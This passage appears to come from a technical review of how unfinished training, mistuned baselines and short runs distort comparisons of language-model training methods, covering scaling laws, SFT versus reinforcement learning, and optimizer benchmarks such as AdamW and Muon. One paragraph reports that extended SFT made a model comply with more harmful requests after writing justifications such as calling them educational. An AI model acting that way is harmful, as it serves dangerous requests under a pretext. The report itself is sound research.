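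Hoffmann and colleagues held that mismatched schedules helped produce Kaplan's recommendation, but Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay is not needed to get Hoffmann's law and that adding it does not close the gap between Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's. Both teams agree that decay lowers the loss, and Porian's team found that the benefit grows with compute. Leaving out decay can raise every model's loss without changing which model has the lowest, as long as the penalty is about the same for every model at a given compute budget.

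Porian's evidence on the cause is stronger because the experiments changed the suspected factors one by one. However, those experiments were about as large as Kaplan's and much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the team tuned its settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might favor that ratio. Hoffmann's explanation is partly right if "schedule" includes warmup, but Porian and colleagues argue that it referred to decay, because the supporting experiment varied only the decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older account, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolation from early, unconverged training.

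### Training shortcuts with finished schedules

A comparison of two methods often penalizes only one of them for an unfinished schedule. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in research on faster training. An experimenter trains a baseline and a new method for the same number of steps, each with a full schedule. The new method takes less time per step, so it finishes first, and the experimenter compares it with the baseline while the baseline is still partway through its schedule.

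Suppose, in the invented example above, that the new method's steps take half as long as the baseline's and that it finishes 100,000 steps with a loss of 2.90. In that time, the baseline has completed 50,000 of its planned 100,000 steps and has a loss of 2.96, so it seems to be behind. A baseline with a planned length of 50,000 steps would have reached 2.90 in the same time.

Kaddour and colleagues found this fault in several papers they examined. They then retested six published methods for speeding up training on Google's language models BERT and T5. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips layers at random. Selective backprop and RHO loss choose which examples to train on. The other two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers. Each run was limited to 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine, and its learning rate decayed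 fully within that time.

The scores below are averages over three seeds. BERT's score comes from GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, and T5's comes from a test of how well a model follows written instructions.

| Method | BERT, 6 hours | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
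| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

Most of the claimed gains disappeared, though layer stacking was a partial exception. On T5, it led the baseline by 4.7 points after 6 hours but was slightly behind after 24. On BERT, it finished 1.1 points above the baseline after 24 hours, but that difference is no larger than the standard deviation of the baseline's scores, and three seeds are too few to tell whether the gain is real.

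Because some methods spend time choosing training examples, Kaddour and colleagues also ran a 12-hour test that did not count this time. In that test, RHO loss reached a slightly better validation loss than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) but a worse GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). Sophia also showed no speedup when its extra calculations were not counted.

The retest changed the tuning, the budgets and in some cases the models as well as the schedule, so we can't tell from it how much of each original gain came from an unfinished baseline. It also covers only single-GPU runs of up to a day. Lion's low scores on BERT varied widely between seeds at 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 13.7. That suggests unstable training and makes the scores weak evidence about Lion in general.

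### A constant rate with a short cooldown

With cosine schedules, a fair comparison at several training lengths needs a separate run for each length. A schedule that needs less compute holds the learning rate constant after warmup and lowers it only in a short final phase, the *cooldown*. This schedule is usually called warmup-stable-decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the emerging standard for pretraining, with the cooldown taking the last 10–20% of steps.

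The constant phase does not depend on the planned length, so one long run can serve several comparisons. The experimenter saves checkpoints along the way and trains a separate cooldown from each. If the lengths are T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_max, and each cooldown takes a share c of its length, the total cost is

(1 − c) × T_max + c × (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_max).

Separate cosine runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter take 70 units of compute in total. Sharing one run and giving each length a 10% cooldown needs only 29.5 units, with 22.5 for the shared run and 7 for the four cooldowns. On these assumptions, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, estimate that Hoffmann's experiments could have used 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

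The saving from a constant learning rate with a cooldown is useful only if the results match those of full cosine runs, and they did in these tests. For a model of 210 million parameters, a 20% cooldown reached almost exactly the same loss as the best cosine schedule at several training lengths. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.20 with a linear cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. But the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, so an experimenter who switches schedules must retune the rate.

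Skipping the cooldowns would save more compute, but the high learning rate still raises the loss of a checkpoint from the constant phase, and its ranking may change during the decay. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared warmup lengths on a 100-million-parameter model, both before and after cooldown. The order mostly held, but the decay favored longer warmups at higher peak rates and at some intermediate checkpoints. The test covered only one setting with one seed. The lead between optimizers can also change late in the decay. Hoffmann and colleagues saw AdamW pass Adam only about 80% of the way through a cosine schedule.

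A cooldown long enough for one network can be too short for another. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026), a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, needed to decay its learning rate over at least 35% of the steps to match a cosine schedule. The 20% cooldown that suits a transformer would leave this network undertrained, even though its learning rate had reached zero.

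A difference in final learning rate can also look like a difference between methods, and which method looks better can depend on the measure. Many cosine schedules stop at 10% of the peak rate. When Hägele and colleagues decayed theirs to zero, the loss improved, but the billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell from 46.26 to 45.88.

All the cooldowns from one long run share the same random initialization, order of examples and hyperparameters. They show how one configuration performs at several training lengths, but not how well the method could do if it were tuned for each length. The best settings can change with training length. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) first tuned a model of 124 million parameters on runs of 2.1 billion tokens. When they tuned AdamW again for 16.8 billion tokens, it did better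 with a longer running average of squared gradients (β₂ = 0.999) than with the widely used β₂ of 0.95.

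## Performance that dips before it recovers

Most of the baselines described so far were still improving when their runs ended, so stopping early made them look weaker than they were. Some models get worse during training before they improve. If a run ends before the recovery, training can appear harmful when more of it would have helped.

A dispute over how to train language models to reason depends partly on a performance curve that dips before it recovers. After pretraining, developers can continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers or with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. According to a widely repeated claim, SFT makes a model memorize its examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it skills that carry over to new tasks.

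### Where the claim came from

The claim takes its wording from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In street navigation, the model gave compass directions during training but had to answer with "left" and "right" in the test.

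In the text-only versions, SFT lowered accuracy under the new rules from 11.5% to 3.4% on the card game and from 80.8% to 1.3% on navigation. Reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint, used the same amount of compute, and raised accuracy to 15.0% and 91.8%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast in more realistic training. They trained two copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one by SFT on a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as instruction-following tests, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement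 learning.

### One epoch against eight

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether some of these failures came from stopping SFT too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with worked solutions. A larger model wrote the solutions, each with a long passage of trial and error before the final write-up, and the team kept only those that reached the correct answer. With batches of 256, one epoch took 80 steps.

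They first trained for one epoch, to match what they describe as Huan's short training. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 14.7% to 44.3%. Outside mathematics, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. On this evidence, SFT on mathematics does little to improve other abilities and damages the more general ability to follow instructions.

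The team then trained the model for eight epochs, testing it along the way. The scores below are averages over three seeds. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

| Step | Epochs | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% |
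| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% |

On IFEval, the model was 28.6 points below its starting score at step 20, 6.0 points below after one epoch and 4.2 points above after eight epochs. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 2.5 points for any score in the table, so the dip is far too large to be due to chance.

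An unfinished learning-rate schedule does not explain the low scores after one epoch. The one-epoch run had completed its schedule by step 80, yet it scored lower than the eight-epoch run at the same step on three of the four benchmarks, and about the same on LiveCodeBench. The dip on IFEval also appeared when the team held the learning rate constant after warmup.

The length of the model's answers is a better explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens before training to 23,300 at step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by step 640. The team capped answers at 32,768 tokens, which probably cut off many answers at step 20 before the model reached a conclusion.

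Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first copies the length and mannerisms of the worked solutions, and only later learns to check its work and abandon a failing approach. On one geometry problem, the model from step 40 repeatedly detected that it was stuck but carried on until it hit the limit. The model from step 640 made an arithmetic error, but corrected it after a second method gave a different answer.

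A further experiment links the dip to the passages of trial and error. When the team removed them and trained on the final write-ups alone, IFEval was 66.8% at step 40 and 71.7% at the end. The team saw no deep dip, although they did not test this run at step 20. But the model learned much less mathematics, reaching only 17.0% on AIME24.

The number of training steps alone does not show whether a model has recovered from the dip. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, the IFEval score was 40.5% after a one-epoch run and 41.6% after a two-epoch run. The smaller updates had apparently left the model in the phase of long, unproductive answers. Ren and colleagues propose answer length as a rough diagnostic, because answers that are still getting shorter suggest that the model is still learning to use what it has copied.

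### Repetition or more steps

Training for eight epochs instead of one increases both the number of weight updates and the number of times the model sees each example. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of 640 steps each.

| Run | Different examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large set, seen once | 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
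| Small set, repeated | 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| Large set, repeated | 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The two runs with a batch size of 32 give the cleanest comparison. Each processed about 20,000 examples, counting repeats, so they differed only in whether the model saw many examples once or a few of them eight times. Repetition scored 13.7 points higher on AIME24 and 13.1 higher on GPQA-Diamond. It also did better on six of the other seven benchmarks, all except HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot false statements. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about long worked solutions.

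Comparing the two repeated sets is a less controlled test of using more examples. Both runs had 640 steps and eight epochs, and the one with the large set did better on most benchmarks. Ren and colleagues credit the greater variety of examples. However, that run also had batches eight times as large, which make each update less noisy, and used about eight times as much compute, so the effects of variety, batch size and compute can't be separated.

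The earlier one-epoch run went through the large set in 80 large batches. Going through the same data once in 640 small batches, which meant eight times as many updates, raised the AIME24 score only from 44.3% to 48.0% and the GPQA-Diamond score from 44.6% to 46.8%. More updates without repetition therefore brought only a small part of the gain from longer training. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at equal batch size, because the best learning rate usually changes with the batch size.

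These results apply to fine-tuning a capable pretrained model, not to pretraining on a small, repeated dataset, which requires stronger regularization.

### When scores do not recover

The same training did little for a weak model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is from the same family but has 1.7 billion parameters. Over eight epochs, its score fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Its GPQA-Diamond answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training. In one example, it repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the token limit. It improved on some tests, including a broad knowledge benchmark, but not on most of those that need long reasoning.

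Larger models did not always recover fully either. InternLM2.5-20B-Base fell from 20.9% to 8.1% on GPQA-Diamond and then climbed to 41.4%, but its IFEval score after eight epochs was 46.9%, still below its starting 51.1%. Similarly, Granite-4.1-8B-Base recovered strongly in science and programming, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Eight epochs of SFT on mathematics therefore harmed instruction following in these two models.

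Poor data had a similar effect on the 14-billion-parameter model. Ren and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The model's LiveCodeBench score dropped from 37.5% to 6.5% by step 40 and recovered only to 20.4% by step 640. A researcher who trained on such data for eight epochs could still conclude that SFT does not generalize.

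Performance can also fall late in training, but a late decline under one schedule does not prove that the model has had too many epochs. When the team doubled the learning rate and held it constant for 16 epochs, AIME24 rose to 56.7% at step 320 and then fell to 37.0% by step 1,280. IFEval dipped, recovered almost to its starting score, and then fell again to 49.5%. With the original learning rate and a cosine schedule, 16 epochs caused no such decline, and AIME24 finished at 68.7%.

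Safety got worse even when reasoning recovered. The team gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests. The share it fully complied with rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after eight epochs, but only to 23.3% when the training solutions had no trial and error. After training on the full solutions, the model often wrote a justification, for example that the request was educational, and then answered. Longer SFT can thus improve one kind of performance outside mathematics while damaging another.

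### What remains of the case for reinforcement learning

The dip weakens one argument for reinforcement learning, because poor transfer from SFT after one epoch does not show that transfer would still be poor after eight. This matters most for Huan's controlled experiment, which used the same base model and similar solutions.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. Short training is less likely to explain this result, because developers had released the models as finished products. But the models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

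Short training does not obviously explain Chu's results either, which look more like overtraining. In the card game with images, more SFT made both card recognition and overall accuracy worse. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, the model kept using the training rule. But their SFT examples did not contain long worked solutions, so the experiment does not show how well SFT on such solutions would have worked.

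More recent evidence also favors reinforcement learning, with a condition. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about invented people. To answer a question such as what job someone's business partner has, the model had to combine facts learned in training with facts given in the prompt. After SFT on these questions, it scored 90.3% on familiar patterns but only 18.4% on patterns that included a type of relationship absent from the training questions.

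Reinforcement learning did much better on the unfamiliar patterns, but only if SFT had first taught the model two separate skills, recalling stored facts and using facts from the prompt. When the model had instead learned the combined questions directly through SFT, reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The experiment used a small model, and small models recovered least in Ren's tests, so a larger model might respond differently to direct SFT.

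Data may also account for part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images and text, and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

Ren and colleagues ran one direct comparison, training the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same problems and for the same 640 updates as SFT. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME24, against 19.7% for the better of two GRPO runs. The IFEval results were close, with SFT at 68.9% and the two GRPO runs at 65.9% and 69.7%.

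The comparison was not matched, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and SFT learned from a stronger model's solutions while GRPO had only the model's own attempts. The GRPO runs also look weak and may themselves be an undertrained baseline. Huan's reinforcement learning took the same base model to 55.7% on AIME24, although with different problems and settings. Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general.

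### Grokking and double descent

Two other patterns can make a short run misleading. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then sharply improves on them. Researchers first described it in small networks learning arithmetic tables. In *epoch-wise double descent*, test error falls, then rises as the network begins to fit individual training examples, including mislabeled ones, and then falls again with further training.

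The dip in Ren's experiment has a different cause from the poor phases in grokking and double descent, which occur when the network is fitting its training set closely or has already done so. Ren's dip was deepest around step 20, a quarter of the way through the first epoch. By then the model had not seen any example twice, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the dip.

In all three patterns, early stopping can end a run before the validation score recovers. Saving checkpoints and letting the run continue avoids this but uses more compute.

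The extra compute may not improve performance. Sharma, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders*, looked for a late recovery in a network that suggests products to customer-support agents at Intuit, a software company. An earlier version had reached its best validation score at epoch 5 and then declined, and the team wondered whether this was the first half of a double descent.

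They trained a network with 37 million parameters for 200 epochs, with no regularization and 15% of the labels corrupted. Earlier research had found double descent to be most pronounced with this kind of label noise. The validation score, which measures how well the network ranks correct products above incorrect ones, peaked at 0.743 at epoch 16, then fell steadily to 0.290 by epoch 199. This was a single run at one network size, so a recovery remains possible under other conditions or after epoch 200, though nothing in the curve suggested one. Changing the network helped more than training for longer. In separate 40-epoch runs, a version with 17 million parameters and no regularization scored 0.692 on the test set, compared with 0.656 for the original, which had 148 million.

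Short training can also make a method look better than it is. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) trained a network on many artificial languages and reported that it could then learn a new language from a few examples, much as a Bayesian model with a built-in preference for simple rules would. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, noted that the network trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 epochs. When they extended this to 55, training loss kept falling but test loss rose, most clearly for languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

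A defender could reply that short training is part of the method, because stopping early keeps the network close to its well-prepared starting point. Well and colleagues answer that the method doesn't provide a way to derive the right number of epochs, and that a real Bayesian learner would normally resist overfitting however long it trained. The short runs can still support a claim about fast learning under a fixed training limit, but they don't show that the network has acquired a lasting preference for simple rules.

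## Baselines run at the wrong learning rate

A run of adequate length can still leave a model undertrained if its learning rate is too low. If we ignore the noise in the valley picture of the loss, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by (1 − ηh), where h measures how steep the sides are. So t steps multiply it by

(1 − ηh)^t ≈ e^(−ηht).

At low learning rates, progress depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 10,000 steps at a tenth of a good rate make as much progress as 1,000 steps at the good rate. If the rate is above 2/h, where h is the curvature, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the loss grows. A real network has many directions, each with its own h. The direction with the largest h limits the usable rate, while those with the smallest h take longest to train, so the best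 rate is often only a little below the one at which training breaks down.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, varied the learning rate of a 130-million-parameter language model while keeping its other settings at their best values. The best rate, 0.008, gave a final loss of 3.529. Half that rate gave 3.550 and twice that rate gave 3.538. At four times the best rate, training failed, with a loss of 7.781. According to a curve the team fitted to its results, the half-rate run did about as well as a well-tuned run would have with 11% less data.

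### Why identical settings are unfair

Researchers often give two methods the same hyperparameters so that only the method differs, but the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes in different optimizers. Lion uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so it moves every weight by the learning rate, η. When gradients are mostly noise, they partly cancel in AdamW's running average, so its typical step is only √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) times η, where β₁ is the share of the old average that survives each step. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, this factor is 0.23, so Lion's steps are more than four times as large as AdamW's at the same learning rate.

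Weight decay has a similar problem, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay setting. An optimizer that needs a smaller η therefore tends to need a larger λ to shrink the weights by the same fraction. This may be why Wen and colleagues found a best weight decay of about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Using the same value for both would handicap at least one of them. Kron, another optimizer in the study, did best at about 0.5 and needed this larger value to beat AdamW.

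### Turning a loss gap into a speedup

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training. Suppose a baseline has trained on D tokens and its loss is g higher than the new method's. To close the gap with more data alone, it must lower its data term, T = B/D^β, to T − g. The speedup factor is therefore

(1 − g/T)^(−1/β).

For AdamW, Wen and colleagues fit β = 0.28. The data term is about 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) at 6 billion tokens, which is a Chinchilla ratio of 1× for their 300-million-parameter model. A loss gap of 0.088 then corresponds to a speedup of 0.824^(−1/0.28), or 2×, and a gap of 0.02 to one of 0.96^(−1/0.28), or about 1.16×. AdamW's loss at this point is 3.264, so a loss difference of less than 3% is enough to claim a 2× speedup.

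| Loss gap | Speedup at 6 billion tokens | Speedup at 48 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07× | 1.14× |
| 0.02 | 1.16× | 1.30× |
| 0.04 | 1.35× | 1.74× |
| 0.088 | 2.00× | 3.86× |

At 48 billion tokens, the baseline's data term has fallen to about 0.28 and its curve is flatter, so it needs proportionally more data to close the same gap.

Small differences in loss caused by the baseline's other settings can also translate into sizable apparent speedups. When the team tuned AdamW for the 300-million-parameter model, the search began at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. By the formula, the total gain of 0.035 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3×, although the learning rate had not changed. Had the team used the starting configuration as its baseline, a rival optimizer no better than tuned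 AdamW could have appeared about 1.3 times as fast.

### A tuned AdamW against ten rivals

For years, AdamW was the standard optimizer for pretraining language models, and many papers claimed to have found a faster one. Wen and colleagues collected these claims, which include speedups of 1.4× for SOAP, 2× for Sophia, Muon and Mars, and 3× for DION. In a study first circulated in 2025, they tested how many of these speedups would remain when the baseline was well tuned.

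Several of the earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning the peak learning rate alone made AdamW up to 2× faster, so one badly set hyperparameter in the baseline could account for an entire claimed speedup.

The team tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in the same way, starting near the settings recommended in each optimizer's original paper. It varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, holding the rest fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. It cycled through all the hyperparameters until no single change helped. AdamW's hyperparameters included the learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size and the limit on gradient size.

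Such a search takes much less compute than trying every combination, but it can stop too early if two settings need to change together. Learning rate and weight decay are an obvious example, because their product determines how much the weights decay at each step.

The full search covered models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters at a Chinchilla ratio of 1×, and the smallest model also at 2×, 4× and 8×. For longer runs of the two larger models, the team retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the team predicted the settings from a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at this size and a ratio of 1× improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

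Muon was the fastest optimizer in most of the shorter runs. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the whole update so that no direction dominates. The table shows how much lower Muon's final loss was than AdamW's.

| Parameters | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
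| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

No optimizer was more than about 1.4× as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including SOAP and Kron, all work on whole matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1× as fast as AdamW, and this speedup no longer led to better benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten tests and Muon 66.98%. The baseline in SOAP's original paper had been tuned separately, and the paper's claimed speedup of 1.4× was among the closest to what the team measured.

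Wen and colleagues also report that the speedups of matrix-based optimizers grow with the amount of data, but this is less certain than their finding that the speedups shrink with model size. They converted losses to speedups using a separate AdamW curve for each model size. With the single curve they fitted across sizes, Muon's speedup on the 300-million-parameter model instead falls as data increases, from about 1.35× at a data ratio of 1× to about 1.15× at 8×.

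The optimizer ranking was sensitive to tuning. SOAP lost most of its lead over Mars on the 520-million-parameter model when run at twice its best learning rate. Rankings also changed during training, with the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossing more than once as the learning rate decayed. One altered weight-decay setting made the loss fall faster early on but level off sooner. The team therefore recommends comparing only final checkpoints.

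Sophia's claimed 2× speedup over AdamW came from a fault in data shuffling. Its developers had tuned AdamW's peak learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than with proper shuffling. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup with shuffled data and models below 0.5 billion parameters. Sophia tended to trail AdamW in the smallest runs and moved slightly ahead in larger ones.

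### The disagreement over Muon and Mars

A second large benchmark produced a different ranking. Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, and at 720 million parameters AdEMAMix and Mars, both relatives of AdamW, performed best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but they found Mars to be slower than Muon, so the two studies directly conflict on Mars.

Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason their results differ from those of Semenov and colleagues. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues tuned with batches of at least 400,000. Mars is designed to reduce the gradient noise that comes with small batches. This should help less with larger batches, so Muon should look better.

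The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Matrix-based optimizers do seem to benefit from large batches. But in the experiments by Semenov and colleagues, Mars did poorly with 16,000-token batches and rose to second place with 262,000-token batches. If Mars succeeded because it reduces noise, it should have done better with the smaller batches. Their 720-million-parameter models also used batches of 1 million tokens, well within the range where Muon should be strong.

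Learning rates may explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Wen and colleagues found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for their 520-million-parameter model. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million parameters; they took these values from smaller models and did not retune them for every optimizer. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate rate for Muon's embedding layer. The version of Muon matters too, since Semenov and colleagues saw a large improvement when they applied weight decay to all its parameters.

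### Does Muon's lead shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues fitted a loss formula to each optimizer and predicted that AdamW would slightly overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1×. Their constants give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The 0.002 difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 and 0.005), so the prediction is effectively a tie.

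Larger studies have been more favorable to Muon. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) says that Liu and colleagues (2025) found Muon consistently twice as fast as AdamW between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues object that the comparison covered only a ratio of 1×, used the same settings for both optimizers and relied partly on intermediate checkpoints. Liu's team also used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (*MuonAll*, 2025). The developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 later adopted the same version of the optimizer (*MeqMuon*, 2026). These uses show that Muon can train very large models, but not how much faster it is than a tuned AdamW.

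*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimizers directly at large scale, mostly on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, Muon scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, against 54.5% for AdamW, and the two tied on coding. On a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW despite using batches twice as large. It scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

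These results are evidence against the idea that AdamW overtakes Muon at around 7 billion parameters, but they do not show whether Muon's speedup shrinks, because Khona and colleagues give no speedup factor. They transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of the updates, and set weight decay to 0.1 throughout, so AdamW may not have performed as well as it could. Their smallest standard batch was 25 million tokens, and they found that AdamW gets worse as batches grow.

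Poor tuning could also have caused the decline, this time by weakening Muon. Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, another matrix-based optimizer, stayed close to 1.4× faster than AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead used the same settings at every size, the speedup quickly disappeared. Scaling Muon's learning rate by a rule that suits AdamW cut its speedup to below 1.1× at the largest size.

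The first study's tuning procedure makes this explanation possible. At larger sizes, Wen and colleagues retuned four settings for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon. They had dropped a setting from the search if one value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in every small-scale test. By the speedup formula, a loss difference of 0.0064 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.13× for a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 8×, which is roughly Muon's whole measured lead.

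*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, also points to weight decay. It replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but with the new rule it was 20–30% faster. Part of that gain comes from the rule itself, which also improved Adam. An 8-billion-parameter run with the rule ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team had chosen both runs' hyperparameters by hand.

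Muon can also be the undertuned baseline. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) introduced a version of Muon whose weight decay falls with the square of the learning rate. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) then tuned the product of learning rate and weight decay just as carefully for ordinary Muon, and about 90% of the reported gain disappeared at small scale. The share that remained grew from about 10% to 21% as active parameters increased eightfold. Small-scale tests can therefore understate a method's value at larger sizes, even with a tuned baseline.

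Other results are mixed. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinks as models grow at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. This need not mean a smaller speedup, because the part of the baseline's loss that depends on the amount of data also shrinks. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon kept its lead per step from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters but was slower in wall-clock time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) finds Muon ahead when both optimizers get equal data, but AdamW ahead on language models when both get equal training time.

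The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters looks doubtful, and at least part of the decline to 1.1× probably comes from how researchers scaled Muon's settings. The size of Muon's advantage over a fully tuned AdamW in much larger language models remains uncertain.

### LoRA and its variants

Fine-tuning research has a similar problem. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices that it trains. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

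Researchers have reported large gains for many variants. PiSSA starts B and A from the strongest components of W instead of from a zero correction, and its paper reported about 10% higher accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weight changes separately, and its paper reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants made their comparisons. Of these, 46 kept the learning rate fixed, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. The team then tested nine variants against ordinary LoRA, searching over learning rates for each method.

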